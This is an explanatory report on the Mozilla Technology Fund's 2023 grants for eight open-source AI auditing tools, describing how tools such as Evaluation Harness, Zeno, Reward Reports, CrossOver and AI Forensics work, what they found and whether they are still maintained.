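# The Mozilla Technology Fund's 2023 grants for open-source AI auditing tools

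## What Mozilla funded in 2023, and on what terms

The Mozilla Technology Fund is a grant programme of the Mozilla Foundation, the US charity that owns the maker of the Firefox browser. It supports open-source projects, whose licences let anyone use, inspect, change and share the code. The Mozilla Foundation (2023) announced the fund's second group of grantees on 3 March of that year. All eight projects were building tools for people who audit AI systems, and each could receive up to $50,000.

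### AI audits and why outsiders need tools

An AI audit is a structured check of whether an AI system meets a stated expectation, such as accuracy, fairness or a legal duty. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to research on discrimination by online platforms. Over the following decade, researchers came to use it for almost any independent assessment of an automated system, including well-known studies of facial recognition and of software that scores criminal defendants for risk.

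In an internal audit, the organisation that builds or uses the system checks it, usually through staff outside the product team. In an external audit, outsiders such as journalists, academics, campaign groups, lawyers or regulators check it. Internal auditors get better access and more cooperation, but they work inside the organisation they are auditing, and critics call audits that give the public false assurance "audit washing". External auditors are independent but often cannot see much, and may not even know where an AI system is in use.

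Much of their work therefore goes into obtaining evidence. Some companies offer an API, an interface that lets a program request data or answers from the company's system, but the company sets the price and can shut it off. An auditor who spoke to Ojewale and colleagues complained that Twitter had begun to charge "astronomical" amounts for access, and another said, "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data." Auditors can also collect data without the company's help, for instance with scrapers, programs that copy what a website displays. A journalist told the researchers that scrapers "break all the time" and take a great deal of work to maintain. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data that users had donated, and auditors in the United States worry about legal risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against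 unauthorised access to computers.

When it opened the round, the Mozilla Foundation (2022) defined an audit tool as "any resource that supports algorithmic analysis and inspection". This very wide definition includes software, datasets, crowdsourcing tools, documentation templates and benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing models). To justify the theme, Mozilla argued that food producers and carmakers face inspection and outside audits, while few mechanisms exist to hold AI systems to account, even though companies and agencies use them in decisions about people's jobs, health, finances and legal status. The comparison only partly holds, because a food inspector has a legal right to enter the factory. An audit tool gives outsiders no such right of access to an AI system, though it can help them examine one without the company's cooperation.

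### The OAT Initiative and its count of 390 tools

Mozilla linked the grants to its Open Source Audit Tooling (OAT) Initiative, which Deb Raji, a Mozilla Fellow and researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, developed and led. *Mozilla Open Source Audit Tooling (OAT) Project*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, describes three planned phases. Raji's team would first survey and classify existing audit tools, then consider ways to fill the gaps, including a public challenge, and finally launch the most promising one.

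The survey became the 2024 paper by Ojewale and colleagues, including Raji. They held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners at 24 organisations and gathered 390 tools: 148 from a first search in August 2022, 181 more by October 2022 and another 61 by September 2023. So Mozilla opened its grant round a few weeks into the search, well before the survey had results. It relied on advice from Raji and from Abeba Birhane, another Mozilla Fellow and co-author, that auditing tools lacked funding.

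The researchers sorted the tools by the stage of an audit at which people use them. By far the largest group, with 184 tools, helps auditors set and manage standards, through statements of principle, checklists and documentation templates. Another 116 analyse a model's performance. After that the numbers drop sharply: 43 tools for discovering harms, 42 for collecting data, 13 for advocacy, 12 for controlled access to a company's own data or models, and 2 for communicating results. (The paper's summary table has slightly higher counts for most stages. Either set adds up to more than 390, so some tools must appear under more than one stage.)

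Mainly because of this imbalance, the researchers argue that existing tools fall short of accountability, by which they mean that whoever runs a system faces real consequences for what it does. Most tools help people measure a system, but few help them find out which systems are causing harm in the first place or make a company respond to the results. In interviews, practitioners said many checklists were vague or focused too narrowly on fairness, and some doubted the validity of popular methods for explaining a model's decisions. They wanted help with cleaning data, but the researchers found no tool for it. The researchers also found no public registry of audit reports. Several barriers, including lack of funding, had little to do with tools.

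The total of 184 standards tools exaggerates how much practical help exists at that stage, because 75 of them are statements of principle and similar documents, which are quick to write. The team searched in English and recruited its interviewees largely through its own contacts, and 22 of the 27 interviews were in North America. These limitations do little to weaken the main finding. Even without the statements of principle, standards and performance analysis together have 225 entries, compared with 58 for harms discovery, advocacy and communication.

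### How the round ran

Mehan Jayasuriya, the Mozilla programme officer who ran the fund, dates its launch to October 2021 in *What is the Mozilla Technology Fund?* (2024). Jayasuriya describes it as drawing on an earlier scheme, the Mozilla Open Source Support Awards. That scheme gave more than $7.8 million to over 140 projects between 2015 and 2020. The fund's first cohort, in 2022, worked on bias and transparency in AI and included the TikTok Observatory, a forerunner of one of the 2023 projects.

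Mozilla opened the second call on 6 September 2022 and closed it about four weeks later. NGOBOX's *Applications Invited for Mozilla Technology Fund*, a grants site's copy of the full call, lists the conditions. Applicants needed a product or working prototype and a core team already in place, and they had to release their work under an open-source licence. They could be based anywhere, though Mozilla particularly encouraged applicants from the Global South and from marginalised groups. According to a second copy, from fundsforNGOs, policy and research proposals were ineligible unless they took the form of software.

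A committee of experts made the final decisions, and applicants could expect an answer within six weeks. The grants ran for twelve months from January 2023. Grantees had to join a monthly call with the other teams to report progress and trade advice. Mozilla Fellows with relevant expertise served as mentors, and the new teams shared a Slack workspace with earlier awardees. Mozilla announced the awards publicly on 3 March, two months into the planned grant year.

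Mozilla does not appear to have published the names of the 2023 committee members. In a public code repository, the Mozilla Foundation lists the four people who chose the 2022 awards: Stefan Baack, Johann Diedrick, Becca Ricks and Raji herself. It described the repository as a work in progress and said it would add committee members as it made new awards.

Because of the prototype rule, most of this money extended tools that already existed, so a finding from one of them in 2023 or later did not necessarily result from Mozilla's $50,000.

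### The eight grantees

Evaluation Harness, Zeno and Reward Reports serve people who can already query a system or know its design. CrossOver and AI Forensics monitor online platforms from outside, partly with simulated users. These are automated browsers or accounts that behave like people so that auditors can record what a platform shows them. Gigbox, Countering Tenant Screening and AI Risk Checklists start from reports by workers, renters and the press. The table follows Mozilla's announcement, except that the country for AI Risk Checklists comes from the Mozilla Foundation's later list of past awards.

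| Project | Awardee | Country | Purpose of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Harness | Big Science | US | Add summarisation data with human judgements, in several languages, to a tool for testing language models |
| Zeno | Carnegie Mellon University | US | Let people explore how an AI model behaves through code and an interactive display |
| Reward Reports | Graduates for Engaged and Extended Scholarship in Computer Science and Engineering (GEESE) | US | Compare a system's behaviour over time with its designers' assumptions |
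| CrossOver | Check First | Finland | Extend the monitoring of platform recommendations from Belgium to seven French-speaking countries |
| AI Forensics | Algorithms Exposed | France | Make tools for investigating TikTok and YouTube recommendations usable by more researchers |
| Gigbox | The Workers' Algorithm Observatory | US | Pool workers' data to audit platforms such as Uber and DoorDash |
| Countering Tenant Screening | Wonyoung So | US | Collect screening reports and the experiences of renters whom landlords turned down |
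| AI Risk Checklists | Responsible AI Collaborative | US | Build open risk checklists on top of the AI Incident Database |

The selection leans towards parts of the audit process that few tools serve. Ojewale and colleagues cite Gigbox as an example of a tool for advocacy, the AI Incident Database for harms discovery, and Tracking Exposed (the earlier name of AI Forensics) for data collection. Only Evaluation Harness and Zeno are plainly performance-analysis tools, and Reward Reports belongs with the documentation templates. Countering Tenant Screening is an awkward fit with the rules, because Mozilla's announcement says it "aims to develop a crowdsourcing tool and/or campaign", which sounds closer to a plan than to a working prototype.

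### How much Mozilla paid

*What's Ahead* (Jayasuriya, 2024) reports that Mozilla gave eight projects $50,000 each, which makes $400,000 in total. Mozilla's call had set a pool of $300,000, enough for six full grants. Its later announcement described the eight grants as "up to" $50,000, which left unclear whether it had enlarged the pool or reduced the awards.

Tax records support the $50,000 figure for one grantee. Intellispect, a site that republishes data from US charities' annual tax returns (Form 990), lists a $50,000 payment from Mozilla to Carnegie Mellon University in 2023 for work on Zeno. For the other seven, the only source for the amount is Jayasuriya's statement. There is little reason to doubt it, since Jayasuriya ran the programme and the total of $400,000 is within the $300,000 to $500,000 that Jayasuriya gives for the fund's annual pool. That total is still a third more than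 Mozilla had advertised.

### What Mozilla reported afterwards

Mozilla has published very little about what the eight grants achieved. Its August 2024 impact report covers the 2022 cohort, and in the closing chapter Jayasuriya promises the 2023 results in a later report. That report seems never to have appeared. In July 2026, the Mozilla Foundation's page of evaluations and lessons still had no impact report for the 2023 cohort. In the 2024 report, the Foundation conceded that it "did not see a huge downstream impact" from the 2022 cohort, although other open-source projects had reused some of its tools, especially those for scraping TikTok.

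Mozilla Foundation's *Sustaining* (2024), part of a look back at 2023, reports that 80% of the fund's projects said they became more sustainable in the year after their award, and 80% said they used the money to expand infrastructure and maintenance. Although the piece also mentions the 2023 auditing cohort, these statistics probably describe the 2022 cohort. Mozilla does not say which cohort answered, but 80% is exactly four of the 2022 cohort's five projects, and no whole number of the 2023 cohort's eight projects gives that figure. Both statistics are based on grantees' own assessments, made to their funder.

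On its page of past awards, the Mozilla Foundation describes the 2023 cohort as eight projects but names only seven. Zeno is missing, although the page links to a profile of Zeno as an awardee. The page has nine entries for the 2024 cohort, while Jayasuriya's account has ten projects. The awardee behind AI Forensics is called Tracking Exposed on this page but Algorithms Exposed in the announcement.

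Superbloom, a design organisation, carried out an outside evaluation of Mozilla's fellowships and awards as a whole, covering the earlier period from 2016 to mid-2020. Its *Mozilla Fellows and Awards Program Timeline* summarises the evaluation. Superbloom ran three surveys and 47 interviews with alumni, current grantees, staff and other funders. Grantees counted the cohort and its contacts among the greatest benefits, and those networks outlasted the funding. Superbloom also found few sources of follow-on money for people leaving the programmes, and it concluded that impact was hard to measure unless a funder planned for it from the start. It suggested, among other things, that Mozilla maintain an up-to-date public database of funded projects.

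### The fund after 2024

Mozilla changed the fund's theme to AI for environmental justice for its third cohort, in 2024. It has not announced a fourth cohort. According to the September 2025 version of Mozilla Foundation's *What We Fund* page, new grantmaking programmes were on hold while the foundation worked out a strategy, and it was not taking applications. Its itemised grants to US organisations fell from $3.78 million in 2023 to $712,000 in 2024, according to Grantable's *Mozilla Foundation*, a profile of the charity's tax filings, though the 2023 figure was unusually high compared with $983,600 in 2022.

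Mozilla resumed grantmaking in a different form in November 2025. On 6 November, the Mozilla Foundation announced an experimental Incubator to help projects move from prototype to sustainability, with AI accountability among the first cohort's subjects (*Good tech needs more runway*, 2025). On 18 November, it committed $1 million over two years to AI and democracy, with $50,000 for each of ten projects and a further $250,000 for each of two finalists (Mozilla Foundation, 2025). Algorithmic accountability was one of several priority areas. According to the Turkish civil-society site STGM, applicants needed a committed team and at least partly open code, and support would last twelve months from June 2026. These terms look similar to those of 2022. Mozilla has since chosen the ten projects.

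The main change is the second-stage money, which the 2023 grantees could not compete for. For most small open-source teams, $50,000 covers a few months of one developer's time.

### When a tool counts as maintained

Jayasuriya wrote that Mozilla wanted the fund's projects to give others code and infrastructure to build on "for years to come". To check this consistently across the eight tools, this report counts a tool as maintained if its code, service or data collection shows activity within the twelve months before the latest page about it. Each judgement includes the date of that page, because a project that was active in 2024 may have become inactive by 2026.

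This is a low standard, since one small bug fix is enough to meet it. It also suits tools like scrapers, which can fail the week a platform redesigns its pages, better than tools like documentation templates, which can stay useful for years without an edit.

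## Tools for people with access to the system: Evaluation Harness, Zeno and Reward Reports

Evaluation Harness and Zeno need a model's outputs, and a Reward Report needs information that usually only the designers have. Evaluation Harness has become a common tool in language-model research, and its developers were still releasing new versions in 2026. The current state of the other two is unclear.

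### How Evaluation Harness runs a benchmark

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In 2020 OpenAI published many test results for its model GPT-3 but not the code behind them. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wanted to run the same tests on its own models, so it wrote replacement code, which grew into Evaluation Harness. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, told the Mozilla Foundation that researchers previously had to do a huge amount of manual work to run benchmarks across different groups' code.

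*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Evaluation Harness keeps benchmarks and models separate. Each benchmark is a "task", usually a short configuration file that names the dataset, gives a template for turning each item into a prompt, and sets the scoring rule. Each model connects through an adapter that takes in text and returns either text or a probability. All tasks use the same few kinds of request, so anyone who writes an adapter for a new model can run hundreds of existing benchmarks on it.

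For a multiple-choice question, the Harness usually does not ask the model to write anything. It places each possible answer after the question and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens:

log P(answer | question) = log p(token 1 | question) + log p(token 2 | question, token 1) + …

These numbers are negative, and a total closer to zero means a more probable answer. The Harness counts the answer with the highest total as the model's choice.

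Long answers are at a disadvantage because each extra token adds another negative number to the total. Suppose that, for a question about which city hosted the 1992 Summer Olympics, the model gives "Rome" a total of -4.0 (a probability of about 1.8%) and "Barcelona" -4.5 (about 1.1%). Rome has the higher total, so the Harness marks the model wrong. The Harness can also divide each total by the answer's length in bytes, which in plain English text is the number of characters. Rome then scores -4.0 / 4 = -1.0 and Barcelona scores -4.5 / 9 = -0.5, so the Harness marks the model right, even though the model's probabilities haven't changed. A third option subtracts the log-probability that the answer would have without the question, so that a phrase doesn't score higher just because it is common.

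### What a benchmark score depends on

The format of the prompt can matter even more. Biderman and colleagues ran five open models from 2022 and 2023 on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, in two formats already used in published research. In one, the model sees only the question, and the Harness compares the full text of the answers. In the other, the prompt also lists the answers with letters, and the Harness compares only the letters.

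| Model | Full-text answers | Lettered answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

The margins of error range from 2.2 to 2.9 points. Guessing would score about 25%, so the results with lettered answers suggest that GPT-NeoX and Falcon have almost no relevant knowledge. But when the researchers read GPT-NeoX's responses, they found that it was failing to follow the format. Mixtral leads GPT-NeoX by 19 points in one format and by 55 in the other. The researchers believe that the developers of the Llama and Mistral models used lettered answers for their published ARC scores without saying so.

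An auditor who quotes a score therefore needs to give the exact prompt and code. This is the best argument for a shared tool, because with one, a task name and version number are enough for someone else to repeat the test. But a shared tool also gives developers a fixed target. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, used particular versions of the Harness, so some people tuned their models to match those versions' formatting details.

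Access is a harder problem for outsiders because many commercial APIs do not return the probabilities that this kind of scoring needs. The auditor must then have the model write an answer and extract the choice by pattern-matching, which can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. Large test suites are also expensive to run through an API. Some companies have given outsiders no access to a model at all, so the only scores are the company's own. Biderman and colleagues complain that the field lets developers "grade their own homework".

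Even a carefully run benchmark may not predict how a model behaves in use. Biderman and colleagues cite research in which probability-based scores disagreed with the answers models wrote out. They also cite studies of safety-trained models that looked less biased on standard bias tests but amplified biases in realistic settings such as medicine. Commercial products also usually add their own instructions, filters and data to the model, which a test of the model alone doesn't cover.

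### The multilingual summary dataset

EleutherAI built the Harness. BigScience, a large research workshop, extended it so that users could try many prompts for one task and see how much the results varied, and EleutherAI later merged this work into the main version. Mozilla named BigScience as the awardee, but the grant went to a team at Brown University and EleutherAI led by Jessica Forde, then a doctoral student at Brown. Forde told the Mozilla Foundation that the team would build a dataset of human-written and machine-generated summaries in ten languages.

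Summaries are difficult to score because a good one can take many forms. A common automatic measure, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary. If the reference has "the minister resigned", a summary with "the minister stepped down" loses credit. The problem is worse in languages with many word endings, because two forms of the same word may not count as a match. To find out whether such a measure works in a language, researchers have to compare its scores with the judgements of people who read that language. Biderman described a common shortcut for Swahili, in which evaluators translate English text into Swahili and back, then run an English benchmark on the result.

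The closest published work is a 2024 study by Forde and colleagues. *Beyond N-Grams*, by Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, reports that the study covered only three languages and treats this as a sign of how hard such studies are to scale up. Their own evaluation covers eight languages from four families of grammatical structure. It is unclear whether Forde's team ever released summaries in all ten languages, so the only visible result is much smaller than the plan Forde described.

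### Evaluation Harness in 2025 and 2026

The Harness is clearly maintained. EleutherAI published a small update on 4 August 2025 with new tasks and fixes (*lm-eval v0.4.9.1 Release Notes*). Version 0.4.10 added benchmarks and expanded support for languages other than English. Its contributors included people at Carnegie Mellon, MistralAI and IBM, so the project does not depend on one small team. By late May 2026 the current version was 0.4.12, according to *lm-eval 0.4.12*, a page on a mirror of Python's public package index, PyPI. The PyPI listing, *A framework for evaluating language models*, also offered a preview of version 0.5.0, a large rewrite that reduces the configuration each task needs.

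In June 2026 depscope's *lm-eval*, an automatically generated package profile, showed 387,619 downloads a week. Many of these probably come from automated systems that reinstall the software for each test run, so the number of users must be far smaller. Mozilla's grant paid for a dataset, and there is no reason to credit the grant with the tool's survival.

### How Zeno finds weak spots

Evaluation Harness mostly reports one score per benchmark. Zeno, which Ángel Alexander Cabrera and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University, helps people find groups of cases on which a model performs much worse than it does overall.

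Before designing Zeno, Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 people who develop or deploy machine-learning systems. Ten built test sets to check particular behaviours, but relied on their own scripts because existing tools did not fit their data or models. The other eight wanted to do more detailed testing. Updates were also a concern. One team switched from Google's speech-to-text service to Amazon's because, after an update, Google's no longer picked up filler words such as "um", which the team's product needed.

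Zeno has a Python interface for programmers and a visual interface for everyone else. A programmer must write one function that runs the model and another that calculates a score for any set of examples. They can also write a function that works out extra facts about each example, such as how loud a recording is, and one that alters the examples, for instance by adding background noise.

Zeno then displays the examples next to charts of their attributes. A user can select the quiet recordings on a chart, see the model's score for them alone, and save them as a "slice", Zeno's term for a subgroup. On a second screen, the user can compare slices across successive versions of a model and set a minimum, such as 70% accuracy on a slice. Zeno marks the versions that fall short and warns about slices whose scores are getting worse.

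The Mozilla Foundation describes a demo in which Zeno compares two transcription models on 2,140 speech samples from 177 countries. The demo uses the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Users can break the rate down by the speaker's continent or the age at which the speaker learned English.

Suppose, for example, that a model has an error rate of 5% on 900 clips from one group of speakers and 30% on 100 clips from another, and that all the clips are the same length. The overall rate is (900 × 5% + 100 × 30%) / 1,000 = 7.5%, which is close to the larger group's rate. But the smaller group's error rate is six times as high, and its clips contain 40% of all the errors even though they make up only a tenth of the total.

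Small groups also give unreliable results. The demo's dataset averages only 12 samples per country, so a high error rate for one country may be due to chance, while comparisons between continents are more reliable. Users can split the data by an attribute only if someone recorded it or a program can work it out from the examples.

In the 2023 paper, Cabrera and colleagues listed automatic search for weak groups as future work. Later that year, Cabrera told Mozilla that the team had built a tool that finds groups with very high error. A search over thousands of possible groups will turn up some with high error by chance, so an auditor should check any finding on fresh data.

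### Zeno's user studies

Cabrera and colleagues tried Zeno with four practitioners. They helped each one set it up, then held a one-hour session that began with a 15- to 30-minute interview.

One participant used 10,000 images to test a model that classifies smartphone screenshots to help people with visual impairments. Within seconds of browsing, the participant noticed new kinds of failure, and then confirmed that the model did worse on rare types of screen. Another audited a breast cancer detector that was about 80% accurate on 6,635 images. The images had few labels, so the participant used a medical imaging library to calculate dozens of extra attributes, and found that the model did significantly worse on dense breast tissue, as human radiologists do. The model's developers had also trained it on many image patches that showed only background, which distorted its overall score.

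A third participant was working on a model that detects which way a person is speaking, with 11,520 recordings. Using Zeno, the participant quickly confirmed an earlier finding that the model worked well at up to three metres but much worse at five.

The last participant, a researcher without a technical background who studies bias in public systems, used Zeno to search two million images from the image generator Stable Diffusion and their prompts. Every image that came up for "scientist" showed a man. Other people had written the prompts, and some may have asked for a man, so the result does not measure how the generator treats a neutral request. But the example shows that outsiders can use Zeno without a company's help when someone has published a large set of the system's outputs.

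The studies are good evidence that Zeno can help people find real faults quickly. They had no comparison group, so they do not show that participants found more faults with Zeno than they would have with their usual methods. They were also too short to test Zeno's features for tracking a model over time.

Mozilla's $50,000 contributed little to these results. The paper came out in February 2023, a month after the grant year began, and it also credits Cisco, Amazon and the US National Science Foundation. In 2024, an update to Evaluation Harness, another grantee's tool, let users send their results to Zeno (EleutherAI's *Releases*).

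It is unclear whether Zeno is still maintained. Carnegie Mellon University's undated *Zeno* page says that the university's researchers maintain the tool. PyPI still offers nine Zeno packages, including one for finding high-error groups. In June 2026 the OECD's catalogue still listed Zeno, but its entry, *Zeno AI Evaluation Platform*, included no use cases. None of this proves activity in 2025 or 2026, so Zeno does not meet this report's test for a maintained tool, though it may still work.

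### What a Reward Report records

Reward Reports, the project from the group GEESE, is a template for recording what a system does over months or years of use, whereas a benchmark or subgroup test measures a model at one moment. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who leads the project, first proposed the idea with three co-authors in the 2022 white paper *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*. They meant the reports to complement datasheets, which describe datasets, and model cards, which describe a trained model's performance and intended uses.

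The name "Reward Reports" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) argue that many other systems behave similarly once their owners retrain them on data generated by their use. One example is predictive policing, in which software sends more patrols to areas with many recorded arrests. The patrols make more arrests there, and the new data makes crime in those areas look even higher.

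A model card written before launch cannot capture this kind of effect. Developers could issue a new card with every update, but Gilbert and colleagues argue that it would still leave out why the designers chose particular learning algorithms, what they expect those algorithms to do and what evidence would challenge those assumptions. This is a fair criticism of most model cards, though a careful team could add the same information to one.

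A Reward Report has six sections:

- **System details** identify who runs the system and when.
- **Optimisation intent** covers what the system optimises, what its designers monitor without optimising, and known failures.
- **Institutional interface** lists the people affected and how they can contest decisions.
- **Implementation** describes the reward, the data and the algorithm.
- **Evaluation** compares test results with any unexpected behaviour in use.
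- **System maintenance** sets out when to revise the report and includes a changelog.

Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the main difference between Reward Reports and other documentation, because designers use it to record what surprised them and what they changed.

### An example: traffic at a motorway exit

The fullest illustration in the paper is an imaginary one, based on real simulation research called Project Flow. California's transport department uses a controller to prevent stop-and-go traffic near an exit in Oakland. The controller recommends speeds to some self-driving cars, which steady the traffic around them. Its reward at each moment is:

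reward = 25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 × (sum over controlled cars of max(1 − h, 0))

Here v is the speed of the traffic in metres per second, 25 is the target speed, and h is a controlled car's gap to the vehicle in front, in seconds. If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and one controlled car follows at 0.6 seconds while the others keep their distance, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 19.96. The formula has no term for lorries or neighbouring streets.

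The changelog then follows the system through its first months:

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | The designers write the first report, from simulation only. |
| January 2021 | The department switches the system on and agrees to review it with Oakland and Berkeley every six weeks. |
| February 2021 | Results are worse than in simulation, so engineers extend the modelled stretch of road from 500 to 800 metres. |
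| April 2021 | Officials report that the controller behaves differently around diesel vehicles. They start to monitor diesel traffic but leave the controller alone. |
| May 2021 | Diesel traffic at the exit has dropped significantly. Officials take no action. |
| June 2021 | Residents of nearby Emeryville complain about diesel vehicles on their streets. Officials trace the problem through the changelog and set up a task force. |

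In this story, the cause is easy to find in June because someone recorded the odd behaviour in the changelog in April. The changelog does not prevent the harm, since officials saw the drop in May and did nothing. Both the problem and its discovery are fictional, so the example shows what the format is for but is not evidence that it works.

### Reward Reports in practice

The paper also contains reports on real systems, including BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta launched in August 2022. Gilbert's team wrote this report from Meta's published documents, with help from the BlenderBot team, and questioned Meta's plan to improve the chatbot through user feedback. Users of the largest version reacted positively only 4% of the time and flagged messages as off-topic only about 1% of the time. If people respond only to exceptionally good or bad messages, their feedback is a poor measure of the rest.

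The report also has gaps. Meta had not said how often it would retrain the model, and the entry on how the system measures its reward is empty. Meta had not updated the chatbot by January 2023, so the changelog had no revisions. A report on MovieLens, a film recommendation site at the University of Minnesota, does cover changes since 1997, but Gilbert and colleagues reconstructed them from a published history.

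In 2023 Gilbert told the Mozilla Foundation that the team was building partnerships with industry. Gilbert also imagined an interface where chatbot users could report strange behaviour, with their comments informing the next edition of a report. It is not known whether any company has adopted the format. Meta helped with BlenderBot, but that falls well short of adoption. It is also unclear whether anyone has updated the project's public collection of reports in 2025 or 2026. The paper acknowledges support from Mozilla, the Center for Human Compatible AI and the Center for Long Term Cybersecurity.

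Companies have reason to hesitate before publishing a complete Reward Report, since it would reveal their mistakes and might help a regulator or a claimant. Records of AI incidents can draw on press coverage, but a Reward Report depends on what the system's designers choose to disclose.

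## Tools that observe platforms through simulated users: CrossOver and AI Forensics

CrossOver and AI Forensics send simulated users to a website from a chosen place to search for a word or load the feed. Auditors then compare the results with those from other places or times, or with the data the company supplies through its API. A simulated user has no history unless the auditor gives it one, so the auditor can change one thing at a time, such as the country. For the same reason, the platform may show it something different from what any real person sees.

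### CrossOver's computers in volunteers' homes

CrossOver began in 2021 as an EU-funded pilot in Belgium, led by EU DisinfoLab. The Finnish company Check First (now CheckFirst) developed the monitoring tools. The other partners were the Dutch-language news outlet Apache and Savoir Devenir, a French media education association. According to CheckFirst's *Introduction to the CrossOver project*, the team monitored seven platforms and put credit-card-sized computers in volunteers' homes. Platforms are less likely to notice automated visits from a home than from a data centre, where most researchers run such programs, and so are less likely to alter the results (CheckFirst's *CrossOver*).

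On YouTube, each device searched for a set of keywords twice a day and recorded the first 24 videos. It then opened each video and recorded the first 20 recommendations, for up to 480 per search. A separate program sent the same keywords to YouTube's official API. If the results differ, researchers who rely on the API alone are studying results that users do not see.

### The search for "Russie"

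On 1 March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU banned the Russian state outlets Russia Today (RT) and Sputnik. *Are YouTube algorithms addicted to State-controlled media?* (Pailleux, Lesplingart and Alaphilippe, 2022) examined what Belgians found after the ban when they searched YouTube for "Russie", the French word for Russia.

A few days before the invasion, videos from RT's French channel made up 14% of the search results in the API data. On 25 February, YouTube recommended the channel's video of Vladimir Putin announcing the invasion after 18 of the top 24 results. The channel disappeared from the data as soon as the ban began.

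CGTN Français, the French-language channel of China's state broadcaster, then rose over several weeks. It supplied 2% of the recommendations on 22 March and 8% a week later. On 12 April it had seven of the top 24 search results in the API data, including the first. The home devices gave similar results that day:

| Source | CGTN Français videos in top 24 | France 24 videos in top 24 |
|---|---|---|
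| YouTube API | 7 | 3 |
| Hainaut | 7 | 3 |
| East Flanders | 8 | 2 |
| West Flanders | 8 | 2 |
| Liège | 6 | 4 |
| Limburg | 8 | 2 |

The results differed slightly between devices. In East Flanders, West Flanders and Limburg, CGTN's highest-ranked video was second rather than first, and in Liège and Limburg its peak came a day earlier. Pailleux and colleagues do not give figures for the other two devices, in Antwerp and Brussels.

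This is good evidence that a Chinese state channel was prominent in Belgian searches for "Russie" in April 2022. The evidence that it replaced RT is weaker, because the home devices did not collect data steadily until early April, so comparing the weeks before and after the ban depends entirely on the API. Claudio Agosti, who founded Tracking Exposed (now AI Forensics), had found that few of the recommendations in YouTube's API matched those on users' screens (Agosti (2023), in *Tracking Exposed Evolution*). The close match in the table is for search results, which may be more uniform than recommendations.

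Also, the ban may not have caused CGTN's rise. CGTN was publishing many videos about the war, which drew thousands of views while its videos on other subjects struggled to reach 1,000. A ranking that favours recent and popular videos could have lifted the channel even if RT had stayed. Pailleux and colleagues acknowledged this possibility and asked YouTube about it on 18 May, but had received no reply when they published in June. The EU funded this work, which came out before Mozilla opened its 2023 round.

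### Xinjiang on Google News

CrossOver's second large study also came from the Belgian pilot. For a year, the team searched Google News in French twice a day for "Xinjiang", the Chinese region where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. Check First's *Is China trying to control the narrative about Xinjiang on Google News?* (2023) counted 1,050 different articles. Six Chinese state outlets published 288 of them (27%), mostly about subjects such as tourism and business.

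But those outlets accounted for only 13% of the times an article appeared in the results. Google displayed 19 articles from the French newspaper *La Croix* 3,695 times, or about 194 times each. It displayed 105 articles from a Chinese government site 2,757 times, or about 26 times each. So the ranking reduced the effect of mass publication but did not remove it. Check First describes six of the top 50 sources as 3% instead of 12%, which makes the outlets look more over-represented than they were.

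A separate study by researchers at the Alliance for Securing Democracy and the Brookings Institution supports the broader concern. They tracked searches for 120 days and found at least one Chinese state outlet in the top ten results for "Xinjiang" on 106 days. On YouTube, they found one on 118 days.

### CrossOver's expansion and present state

Mozilla's grant was for 14 more devices in seven places: Québec, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, France, Mali, Morocco, Senegal and French-speaking Switzerland (Mozilla, *Auditing AI*, 2023). In July 2023, the team was still adding them. CheckFirst has since confirmed that Mozilla supported the expansion, but it does not appear to have published how many devices it installed or where. It now describes CrossOver as active in about 15 countries in Europe and Africa, so at least some of the planned devices were probably installed, but that description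 does not include Canada and so does not cover Québec.

Comparing official data with what the devices were shown became harder during the grant year. Guillaume Kuster of CheckFirst told Mozilla that Twitter's new API charges, and those Reddit was planning, made the official data difficult to get.

CrossOver is still maintained, going by the account of its developer, CheckFirst. The company released a test version of a third edition in 2025, and in August 2026 its *CrossOver Monitoring* listed TikTok, YouTube, Bluesky, Amazon, Google search and Bing as the tool's current platforms. CheckFirst now lists Twitter, Reddit and Google News as platforms that CrossOver used to cover, though it used the tool in 2025 to monitor tweets promoting the Pravda network of websites. It now offers CrossOver to "customers", including people who want to know what minors may see.

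CrossOver still visits only websites, never apps, and never logs in. This works better for search engines than for TikTok, where most people use the app and the feed depends heavily on what they have watched. CrossOver can show what a platform offers a new visitor in Dakar or Liège, but not what a particular teenager sees after a month of use.

### What the TikTok Observatory found in Russia

AI Forensics, a non-profit registered in France, has more experience with simulated users that have accounts and a history. It grew out of Tracking Exposed, which Agosti started in 2016, and took its present name in May 2023. Mozilla announced the award under the name Algorithms Exposed, which comes from an earlier research project that Agosti's team ran with the University of Amsterdam.

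Mozilla first funded the group on 21 February 2022 to build the TikTok Observatory, a set of tools for studying which videos TikTok recommends or suppresses. TikTok had no public API for researchers at the time. Russia invaded Ukraine three days after the award, and the team shifted its focus to Russia.

On 6 March, TikTok said it would suspend livestreams and new uploads in Russia because of a new law against "fake news" about the army. Romano, Faddoul and colleagues (2022), in *TikTok content restriction in Russia*, found that TikTok had gone much further. They ran automated browsers through Russian internet addresses, and their searches began to fail. From 8 March, every foreign account they tried had an empty page, including those of the United Nations, the BBC and the ten most-followed people on TikTok. TikTok's servers still returned each account's details but not its videos, which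 showed that TikTok itself was withholding them, since a Russian network operator could not have produced this result by blocking the site.

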